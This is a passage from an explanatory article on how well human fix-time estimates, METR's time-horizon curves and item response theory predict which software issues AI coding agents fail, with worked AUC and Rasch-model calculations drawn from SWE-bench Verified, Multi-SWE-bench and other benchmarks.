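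The share of failures in each time bucket depends on the mix of issues. *SWE-bench Multimodal* reports time estimates for a sample of 100 issues, with 13% under 15 minutes, 43% from 15 minutes to an hour, 38% from 1 to 4 hours and 6% over 4 hours. If Claude Opus 4.5 kept the same failure rate in each bucket, it would resolve about 59% of a backlog with that mix. About 70% of its failures would be on issues above an hour, so not delegating those issues would prevent most of the failures. A team therefore needs to know the mix of its own backlog before it can tell how useful time estimates will be for delegation.

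### How well does the bucket pick out the failures?

As in the ten-issue example, the AUC comes from pairing every failure with every success and counting ties as half. Vals AI does not publish AUCs, so the figures below are calculated from its rounded percentages and overall scores.

Claude Opus 4.5's 118 failures and 382 successes make 118 × 382 = 45,076 pairs. The failure has the longer estimate in these:

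- 66 failures in the second bucket × 170 successes in the first = 11,220
- 25 failures in the third × 365 successes in the first two = 9,125
- 3 failures in the fourth × 382 successes in the first three = 1,146

That makes 21,491 pairs. The two issues share a bucket in another 24 × 170 + 66 × 195 + 25 × 17 = 17,375 pairs. In the remaining 6,210, the failure has the shorter estimate. The AUC is therefore

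(21,491 + 17,375 / 2) / 45,076 = 0.67.

When a failed issue and a resolved issue are in different buckets, the failed issue has the longer estimate 78% of the time. But in 39% of failed-resolved pairs, both issues are in the same bucket, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart. The four buckets could not have produced a perfect AUC. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 had failed all 45 issues above an hour and its other 73 failures had all been in the middle bucket, the AUC would have been only 0.85. Finer time estimates might do better than 0.67, but only if they were accurate within each bucket.

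The same calculation for all seven models gives the following results. The AUC is a range where two sets of whole numbers fit the rounded percentages.

| Model | Failures | Failures on issues under an hour | AUC of the time bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 228 | 189 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 118 | 90 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | 45 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 | 29 | 0.46 to 0.48 |
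| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 18 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 18 | 18 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 11 | 0.61 to 0.64 |

For a long time, the time ratings remained just as useful for ranking issues as models improved. GPT-4o's results in *Multi-SWE-bench* give an AUC of 0.69, close to Claude Opus 4.5's, although GPT-4o failed nearly three times as many issues. Inkling Small, which resolves 82% of the benchmark in Vals AI's comparison, has an AUC of 0.72. The ratings predicted failures modestly better than guessing, but in a large share of pairs they ranked the two issues wrongly or were the same for both.

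Among models that resolve more than 90% of issues, the AUC is often close to 0.5, the value random guessing would give. Kimi K3's AUC is slightly below 0.5 because the model failed about 8% of the issues rated quickest to fix and only 5% of the next group, so the ratings were no better than chance for predicting which issues it would fail.

These last figures are based on very few failures. DeLong's method, the usual way to estimate sampling error for an AUC, gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5. For DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with 18 failures, the interval is about 0.39 to 0.62, so the ratings probably predict its failures less well than Claude Opus 4.5's. For Claude Opus 5, with 15 failures, the interval is about 0.46 to 0.78, so the ratings could be no better than chance or could predict its failures better than they did Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

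The small number of failures is a separate problem from the coarse buckets. Even with the coarse buckets, the AUC could have reached 0.98 if all 15 of Claude Opus 5's failures had been among the slowest issues. The ratings could therefore have predicted these failures well, but for most of the strongest models they did not. The reason may be flawed tests, familiarity with the public fixes or something else.

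### Do time ratings predict failure on other benchmarks?

SWE-bench Verified has only 45 issues estimated to take more than an hour, all from Python projects. *Multi-SWE-bench* covers seven other languages, and 608 of its 1,632 issues are estimated to take that long. Two annotators rated each issue and then agreed on a final label, and a team of experienced engineers checked samples of their work. The paper combines the two longest time buckets.

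Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had the best overall results in most of these languages when run with a scaffold called MopenHands. The table gives its resolve rates, with SWE-bench Verified in the first row for comparison.

| Language | Issues | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 h | Over 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python (SWE-bench Verified) | 500 | 72% | 45% | 11% |
| Java | 128 | 48% | 23% | 0% |
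| C++ | 129 | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 30% | 8% | 3% |
| Rust | 239 | 21% | 13% | 15% |
| C | 128 | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Go | 428 | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| TypeScript | 224 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| The seven languages without Python | 1,632 | 16% | 11% | 3% |

Slow issues again fail more often, and this time there are enough of them to make the result convincing. Across the seven languages, the 95% interval for the resolve rate on issues estimated to take more than an hour is about 2 to 5%. The AUC of the three time buckets is 0.67, the same as for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Time estimates were therefore about as modestly predictive of failure outside Python, at least for this model.

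Failure rates, however, differ greatly between languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 11% of the Python issues above an hour and the same share of the Go issues under 15 minutes, so a failure rate measured on Python bugs would not hold for Go bugs with the same time estimate. Outside Python, the best of these combinations still failed to resolve 84% of the issues that take a developer less than 15 minutes, so *Multi-SWE-bench* overstates what the agents can do when it concludes that they can mainly handle such issues.

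In TypeScript, failure rates hardly differ between the buckets, but the scaffold seems to be the cause. With another scaffold, MSWE-agent, the same model resolved 21% of the quickest TypeScript issues, 9% of the middle group and 3% of the slowest. If an agent has trouble operating in a repository, it will fail quick and slow issues alike, and the time estimate will do little to predict which ones it fails.

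Failure rates from small buckets are unreliable here too. *Multi-SWE-bench* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with MSWE-agent resolved none of the quickest JavaScript issues but 7.6% of the middle group, and takes this as a sign that the scaffold suits JavaScript badly. The quickest bucket has only ten JavaScript issues. An agent that resolved 7.6% of such issues on average would resolve none of the ten about 45% of the time, so chance alone could explain the reversal.

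Mobile apps are a harder test. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) contains 407 issues from 19 apps, divided almost equally by estimated fix time into under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. Four models, run with an adapted version of Agentless, resolved about 8% of the quickest issues, between 1.5% and 4.4% of the middle group, and none of the 130 slowest.

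Some of those failures happened because the models didn't find the right files. When Fakorede and colleagues gave the models a list of the files the reference patch changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 13% of the quickest issues, 3% of the middle group and 1% of the slowest. The list helped mainly on quick issues, so the gap between quick and slow issues grew, and the model still failed on nearly all the slow ones.

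These labels reflect time less purely than OpenAI's do, because the annotators also considered how many files the fix changed and how much knowledge of the app framework it needed. Any of these factors could explain the differences between the groups.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appears in Vals AI's comparison, where it fails 17% of the Python issues rated under 15 minutes. It failed 92% of mobile issues in the same time range when it wasn't told the relevant files. Part of that difference is probably due to the fixed Agentless workflow used on the mobile issues, which gives the model less freedom to explore and retry than mini-swe-agent does. The mobile fixes were also much larger, averaging 335 changed lines in 13 files across the whole benchmark, compared with 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified. Within each benchmark, longer estimates go with more failures, but the failure rate for the same estimate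 can differ greatly between benchmarks.

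## How does METR turn task length into a prediction of failure?

The four time buckets of SWE-bench Verified give four failure rates per model. METR's method replaces these with a smooth curve that predicts the model's success rate on a task of any length. METR first fitted such curves to its own tasks, most of which it had timed people doing, and then to SWE-bench Verified.

### Timing people and models on the same tasks

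The original study by Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three suites:

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names.
- HCAST has 97 tasks from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between 1 minute and 30 hours. One of them, with a human time of 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data files from one format to another.
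- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, all rated at 8 hours.

METR's staff did the SWAA steps. For the longer suites, METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two longer suites succeeded, and researchers had to estimate the time for 21 HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to do as well as they could, and their average score became the score a model had to reach.

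Each model then attempted each task about eight times, working through a scaffold. Every run counts as either a success or a failure.

### From results to a curve

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

- p is the probability that the model succeeds at the task.
- t is the task's human time.
- h is the model's time horizon, in the same units as t.
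- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e (about 2.718) is its base.

If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. h does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. The formula can also be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), so task length and horizon affect p only through their ratio.

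METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are very similar, such as making crosswords of different sizes, so each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. METR's method sets each task's difficulty beforehand as the logarithm of the time a human takes, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from the models' results.

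Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is enough to estimate β. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). If t is five times shorter than h, β is 0.86. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a 30-minute task, (30/60)^0.86 is 0.55, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.55, or 64%. The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths and for horizons of 12 and 40 hours.

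| Human time | 1-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 89% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 30 min | 64% | 94% | 98% |
| 2 h | 36% | 82% | 93% |
| 8 h | 14% | 59% | 80% |

As task length rises from 5 to 30 minutes, success falls by 25 percentage points for the model with a one-hour horizon but by less than 2 points for the model with a 40-hour horizon, a drop few benchmarks could detect. The curve therefore predicts that quick and slow issues will have nearly equal resolve rates once models are strong enough.

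But the ratio between the failure rates does not shrink. With a 40-hour horizon, the model is still more than four times as likely to fail a 30-minute task as a 5-minute one. If we represent each bucket of SWE-bench Verified by a single time, as METR's conversion does, this model should fail about one issue in the shortest bucket, six in the next and three or four above an hour. The time bucket would then have an AUC of about 0.73, almost the same as for a model with a one-hour horizon (0.72). So the curve can explain why the gap in resolve rates narrowed among the strongest models, but not why the buckets predicted the failures of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 no better than chance.

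### How much of the difference between tasks does human time explain?

Human time strongly predicts model success on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in these averages. This is a correlation of about −0.9, which is much stronger than the relationship on SWE-bench Verified, where the AUC is 0.67.

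Much of this strength comes from the range of task lengths, from about a second to 30 hours. Under the earlier formula for a narrowed range, a correlation of 0.9 would shrink to 0.57 if the (logarithmic) times in SWE-bench Verified had a third of the spread of those in METR's suites, which is a rough guess. The suites also contain different kinds of task. SWAA consists of multiple-choice and fill-in questions, while RE-Bench consists of research projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 100% of its runs on SWAA, 58% on HCAST and 4% on RE-Bench, but some of the correlation may reflect the kind of task rather than its length.

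Within a narrower range of task lengths, difficulty can be almost unrelated to time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curves also predicted results on held-out task families better than a straight-line version on all 12 scores they computed. By their account, a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

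The flat stretch includes METR's single-number estimates for the two shortest buckets, which contain most SWE-bench Verified issues. Yet most models clearly do worse in the second bucket than in the first. This could mean that the flat stretch is specific to METR's tasks, or that the annotators' ratings reflect something besides time, such as the size of the patch they had just read.

Even among tasks of similar length, results differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern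 across all the models. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by a curve like METR's, all of a model's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%.

Different models also tend to fail the same tasks for reasons that length does not capture. When Kwa and colleagues removed the success rate that length predicts, the correlation between two models' results across tasks fell from about 0.7 to 0.38 on average. A team deciding what to delegate therefore has reason to look for predictors besides length.

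### What messiness adds

METR suggests messiness as another possible predictor, meaning features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out. Two contractors and a researcher counted how many of 16 such features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The features include having no supplied way to check an answer, having to seek out information, and being able to make an irreversible mistake. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

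On HCAST, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. That share may be too high, because METR chose features that it already expected to trouble current models. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half.

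It is unclear how much messiness would help predict failure on SWE-bench Verified. Agents cannot see the hidden tests and must devise their own checks, but this is true of every issue, so it does not help rank them. OpenAI's screening also removed many of the vague issues, which would probably have scored highest for messiness.

In a small experiment on a single task, METR found that making the task messier slowed people down but made a model more likely to succeed. In the original task, the solver had to find a fact in "the AR report" somewhere in a collection of folders. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and no longer named the report in the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document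 was called the "ARA report", and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, o1 searched more broadly.

### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six models from late 2023 and 2024. They estimated each issue's length as the geometric mean of the ends of its time bucket, taking 16 hours as the upper end of the longest bucket. They treated issues from the same repository as a family, so that Django would not dominate, and fitted the same logistic curve.

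| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

Horizons grew roughly exponentially on both sets of tasks, but they doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Claude 3 Opus's horizon is nearly eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while o1's is slightly longer.

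The lowest horizons are extrapolations that depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. No issue has a time below 3.9 minutes on this scale, so a horizon of 0.8 minutes only means that Claude 3 Opus failed well over half of even the quickest issues.

METR attributes the difference in growth to the ratings, because its contractors took far longer than estimated on the quickest issues but not on the slower ones. Weak models resolve mainly quick issues, so if those issues take half an hour, the weak models' horizons are too short. The horizons of stronger models depend more on the slower issues, so the error affects them less. Correcting the ratings would raise the horizons of the early, weak models most and make the growth look slower.

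A rough calculation suggests this explanation could be sufficient. From the shortest bucket to the 1-to-4-hour bucket, the estimates increase by a factor of 31 and the contractors' times by a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in the estimates is about 2.5 times as large. If that ratio holds across the whole range, correcting for it would reduce the 62-fold growth from Claude 3 Opus to o1 to about fivefold, close to the sixfold growth on METR's tasks. The doubling time would become about 173 days, somewhat longer than METR's 143 days.

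But this correction rests on only six timed issues. Better scaffolds may also have contributed, since the published results come from different teams. The replication does show that the same six models, with the same successes and failures, would have very different horizons if their issues had contractor times instead of annotators' estimates.

### Newer tasks and longer horizons

Models soon became too capable for the original suites, so in January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about 3.6 hours, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. All the new estimates were within or close to the old margins of error, but the measured speed of progress changed mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

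By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of those have only estimated human times. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

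METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added tasks that are more open-ended and take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The 40-hour column in the worked example is therefore realistic for the strongest models, at least on tasks like METR's.

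The same models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length predicts failure poorly when the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a good answer. SWE-bench Verified mostly avoids that difficulty because its tests determine whether an issue counts as resolved.

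Horizons also vary widely between domains where answers are easy to check. METR repeated its analysis on other benchmarks in July 2025. According to a later note by Thomas Kwa on the method's limits (METR, 2026), horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little correlation between human time and success on questions about videos, and so doubted that a horizon made sense there.

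Kwa also mentions an exception much closer to repository issues, SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Prices may also reflect urgency or a client's budget, so this is weaker evidence against human time as a predictor than the same result on timed jobs would be. It still shows that human time may not predict success on other software work as strongly as it does on METR's tasks.

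### Criticisms of the time horizon

Critics have objected most often to the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons were between 1 and 4 hours that year, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Kwa agrees that the lack of longer tasks had become a problem, and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But he defends the long-run trend. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so errors in individual tasks hardly affect the slope. An unusually hard or easy sample also shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

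The January revision only partly addressed the criticism. It raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, so "human time" is an estimate for most of the tasks that now separate the strongest models, as it is on SWE-bench Verified.

Task length also depends on who does the task, since METR's contractors were far slower than its maintainers on the same issues. Kwa adds that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, but he argues that any convention involves judgement and that applying it consistently matters most.

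METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR left them out because many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to the contractors and got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though the contractors could work for up to 8 hours on a task.

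Random error has the opposite effect. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the longest recorded times are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

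These two kinds of error affect failure prediction differently. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the order of the tasks and the AUC would stay the same. Random errors change the order and make time a worse predictor. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation therefore supports the estimated pace of progress, but it doesn't show that human times rank individual tasks well.

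METR regards the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, often changing them by a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the newer suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found the high scores legitimate. Kwa also acknowledges that METR's choice of tasks may be biased, since it mostly builds ones that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two.

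The logistic curve can also produce odd horizons, because it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Flawed tests on SWE-bench Verified could distort a horizon in the same way, because they make even strong models fail some issues that are quick to fix.

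Others doubt that the horizons apply to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that an 8-hour horizon refers to what a newcomer could do in 8 hours. The difference between newcomers and insiders could explain much of Naam's gap if the companies measured tasks by the time their own staff would need.

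A team that wants to delegate issues usually needs a success rate much higher than 50%, and the method is least useful there. Kwa estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them. The two shortest buckets of SWE-bench Verified come close to that number of tasks, but nearly half of the benchmark comes from Django, and too many of the benchmark's issues have flawed tests or descriptions.

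## What do the models' own results say about which issues are hard?

Researchers can infer each issue's difficulty from which agents resolved it and which failed, rather than timing people as METR does. They can then check engineer time against that difficulty, provided that different agents tend to fail on the same issues.

### Do agents fail the same issues?

Engineer time gives an issue the same value for every agent, so the agreement between agents limits how well it, or any other predictor of this kind, can predict their failures. If the results of many agents have an average pairwise correlation of 0.25, no single set of issue scores can have an average correlation above 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with the individual agents' results. If the agents' failures were unrelated, the limit would be zero, though engineer time might still predict one agent's failures by luck.

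Groups of agents agree closely on which SWE-bench Verified issues are hard. In *DARE*, Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) split the 125 public agent configurations with results for all 500 issues into two groups in four ways. For each split, they ranked the issues by the share of agents in each group that failed them, then compared the two rankings.

| How the agents were divided | Groups | Rank correlation |
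|---|---|---|
| Model developer (same scaffold) | 12 with OpenAI models, 9 with Anthropic models | 0.81 |
| Scaffold | 41 with mini-SWE-agent, 84 with others | 0.91 |
| Submission date | earlier half, later half | 0.92 |
| Overall resolve rate | higher half, lower half | 0.89 |

The later agents failed fewer issues, but the order of difficulty hardly changed. Lee and colleagues attribute the lowest figure partly to the small groups, since a failure rate based on 9 agents can take only ten values. The figure for scaffolds may be high partly because many leaderboard entries are different scaffolds around the same few Claude models.

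A team usually runs one agent, though, and two individual agents agree much less than two group averages do, because averaging evens out the differences between individual agents. If any two agents' results correlated at 0.29, the averages of 12 agents and of 9 would still correlate at about 0.81. In that case, even if engineer time matched the average failure rates perfectly, its average correlation with single agents' results could not exceed about 0.54.

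In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of individual agents on issues from outside SWE-bench Verified. Two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, ran the same Qwen3.5 model on 7,102 shared issues. SWE-agent resolved 47% of them on average and OpenHands 33%, and the rank correlation between their per-issue resolve rates was 0.67. Each scaffold had only about two runs per issue, so some of the disagreement is due to chance. Correcting for this with Spearman's formula would raise the correlation to roughly 0.79. The remaining disagreement suggests that changing the scaffold changes which issues are hard, as well as how many the agent resolves.

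A single agent is much more consistent with itself. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how far repeated attempts at an issue share an outcome, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all attempts at each issue end the same way. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 for all four combinations of model and scaffold. For one of them, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder, they also predicted the outcomes of half the attempts at each issue from the success rate in the other half, with an AUC of 0.97. An agent's failures are therefore highly predictable from its other attempts at the same issue. Time buckets achieved an AUC of 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, which leaves a lot unexplained by comparison, even allowing for the different issues and agents.

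Agreement between agents from different developers can be weaker. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a Claude agent and an agent based on OpenAI's Codex attempted the same 15 tasks several times. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.75, but on 6 tasks, one agent had mixed results while the other always succeeded or always failed.

Two of the strongest recent models agree least about which tasks are hard. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 new tasks that engineers wrote for codebases they knew, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar overall scores, 67% and 64%, but their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on 8 and GPT-6 Astra ahead on 6.

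Chance explains little of the disagreement between the two models. Each score is an average of five runs, and runs at the same task typically varied by 14 points for Claude and 7 for GPT-6 Astra, whereas scores on different tasks varied by about 24 and 28 points. The choice of tasks probably explains more. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for current models, which lowers the correlation by removing easy tasks that both would have solved. Still, a team that gives its agents only difficult work would be selecting tasks in a similar way. If many models agreed no better than these two, any single measure of difficulty would have an average correlation of at most 0.65 with their individual scores.

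### How item response theory estimates difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) was developed for examinations, where students differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty. Here the agents are the students and the issues are the questions. The data form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each issue. A cell is 1 if the agent resolved the issue, 0 if it tried and failed, and blank if it didn't attempt the issue.

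The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each agent one number for ability, θ, and each issue one number for difficulty, b. The probability that the agent resolves the issue is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. Each unit of ability above difficulty multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. The formula has the same S-shape as METR's time-horizon curve, but the difficulty b comes from the agents' results instead of the time people take to complete a task.

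A small invented example shows how difficulty can be estimated without knowing anyone's ability. A hundred agents attempt issues A and B:

| | Resolve B | Fail B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve A | 40 | 28 |
| Fail A | 7 | 25 |

The 65 agents that resolve both issues or neither don't affect the comparison of A and B. Of the other 35, 28 resolve only A and 7 resolve only B, a ratio of 4 to 1. Under the Rasch model, this ratio estimates e raised to the difference in difficulty, whatever the agents' abilities. B is therefore an estimated ln 4, or about 1.4 units, harder than A.

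That difference gives predictions for any agent. An agent with a 50% chance of resolving A has a quarter of those odds on B, or a 20% chance. A stronger agent, with an ability two units above A's difficulty, should resolve A 88% of the time and B 65% of the time. Software fits the model to a whole table at once by finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded ones and zeros.

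If every agent has attempted every issue, the Rasch model puts the issues in the same order as their failure rates, the measure Lee and colleagues used. The model becomes more useful when some agents haven't attempted some issues. Suppose only weak agents, with an ability of −1, have tried issue P and only strong ones, with an ability of 2, have tried issue Q, and half of each group succeeds. Both issues have a failure rate of 50%, but P's difficulty is −1 and Q's is 2. An agent halfway between the two groups should resolve P 82% of the time and Q 18% of the time.

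Missing results are common when researchers combine benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted the Rasch model to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, and fewer than one in six agent-task pairs had a result. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, link benchmarks by splitting an agent's ability into one number for its language model and one for its scaffold, because different leaderboards share individual models and scaffolds more often than complete agents. Their model assumes that a better scaffold improves the odds on every issue by the same factor. The imperfect agreement between SWE-agent and OpenHands makes that doubtful.

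### What a difficulty score means

A difficulty of 1.4 has no meaning by itself, because the probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero. The scale also contains no information about minutes. To express difficulty in human time, someone has to compare it with tasks that people have been timed on.

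The score also depends on everything that makes agents fail, whether or not it would slow an engineer down. Krsteski and Meyer note that it can reflect how strict the tests are, how familiar the task is and whether a solution is possible. For example, the Pylint issue whose tests require an unmentioned function name would get a high difficulty score even if the repair took five minutes. Including these factors helps predict benchmark results, but it means a mismatch between the score and engineer time could come from a bad test as easily as from a weakness in the models.

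Krsteski and Meyer also measured how much of a high AUC can come from differences in agent strength, which complicates the interpretation of Stanford's 0.941. Their model had an AUC of 0.937 on the results it was fitted to, and still had 0.715 when they gave every task the same difficulty. A predictor with no information about the tasks can therefore score higher than the 0.67 that time buckets achieve for a single model, so to be fair, engineer time should be compared on how well it orders the issues.

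### Issues that separate agents well or badly

The Rasch model assumes that ability matters equally on every issue. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each issue a second number, its discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

With a high discrimination, the chance of success rises steeply as ability passes the issue's difficulty. With a low one, weak agents sometimes succeed and strong agents sometimes fail. Both issues below have a difficulty of 0:

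| Agent's ability | Issue with a = 3 | Issue with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 73% |

The weak agent does worse on the first issue and the strong agent does worse on the second, so which issue is harder can depend on the agent even though the two difficulty scores are equal. The unit of the scale also becomes arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged.

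Some results do not fit even the two-parameter model, which normally requires discrimination to be zero or positive and so can't represent a task on which the better agent reliably does worse. One task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* concerns how Asynq, a program for managing queues of background jobs, should handle cancelled jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score on the benchmark but scored zero on all five runs at this task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score was less than half of Claude's, averaged 76% on it.

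### Issues that all agents fail, or none

An issue that no agent has resolved has no finite difficulty. In the example with 100 agents, if none had resolved B, the number resolving only B would be zero and the ratio would be infinite. The data would show that B is too hard for these agents, but not by how much. Similarly, the difficulty of an issue that every agent resolves tends to minus infinity.

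*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 issues that none of them resolved and 29 that all of them did, together 17% of the benchmark. The Rasch model can't rank the 55 against one another because their records are identical, but results from stronger agents can distinguish some of them. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 issues in Vals AI's comparison, so it must have resolved at least 40 of the 55.

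Researchers get finite scores by adding a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, made before seeing any results. The prior largely determines the score of an issue that every agent solved or every agent failed. For example, if 19 agents of average ability all fail an issue and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the most probable difficulty is about 2.1 when the prior's standard deviation is 1 and about 3.8 when it is 3.

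### From difficulty to minutes

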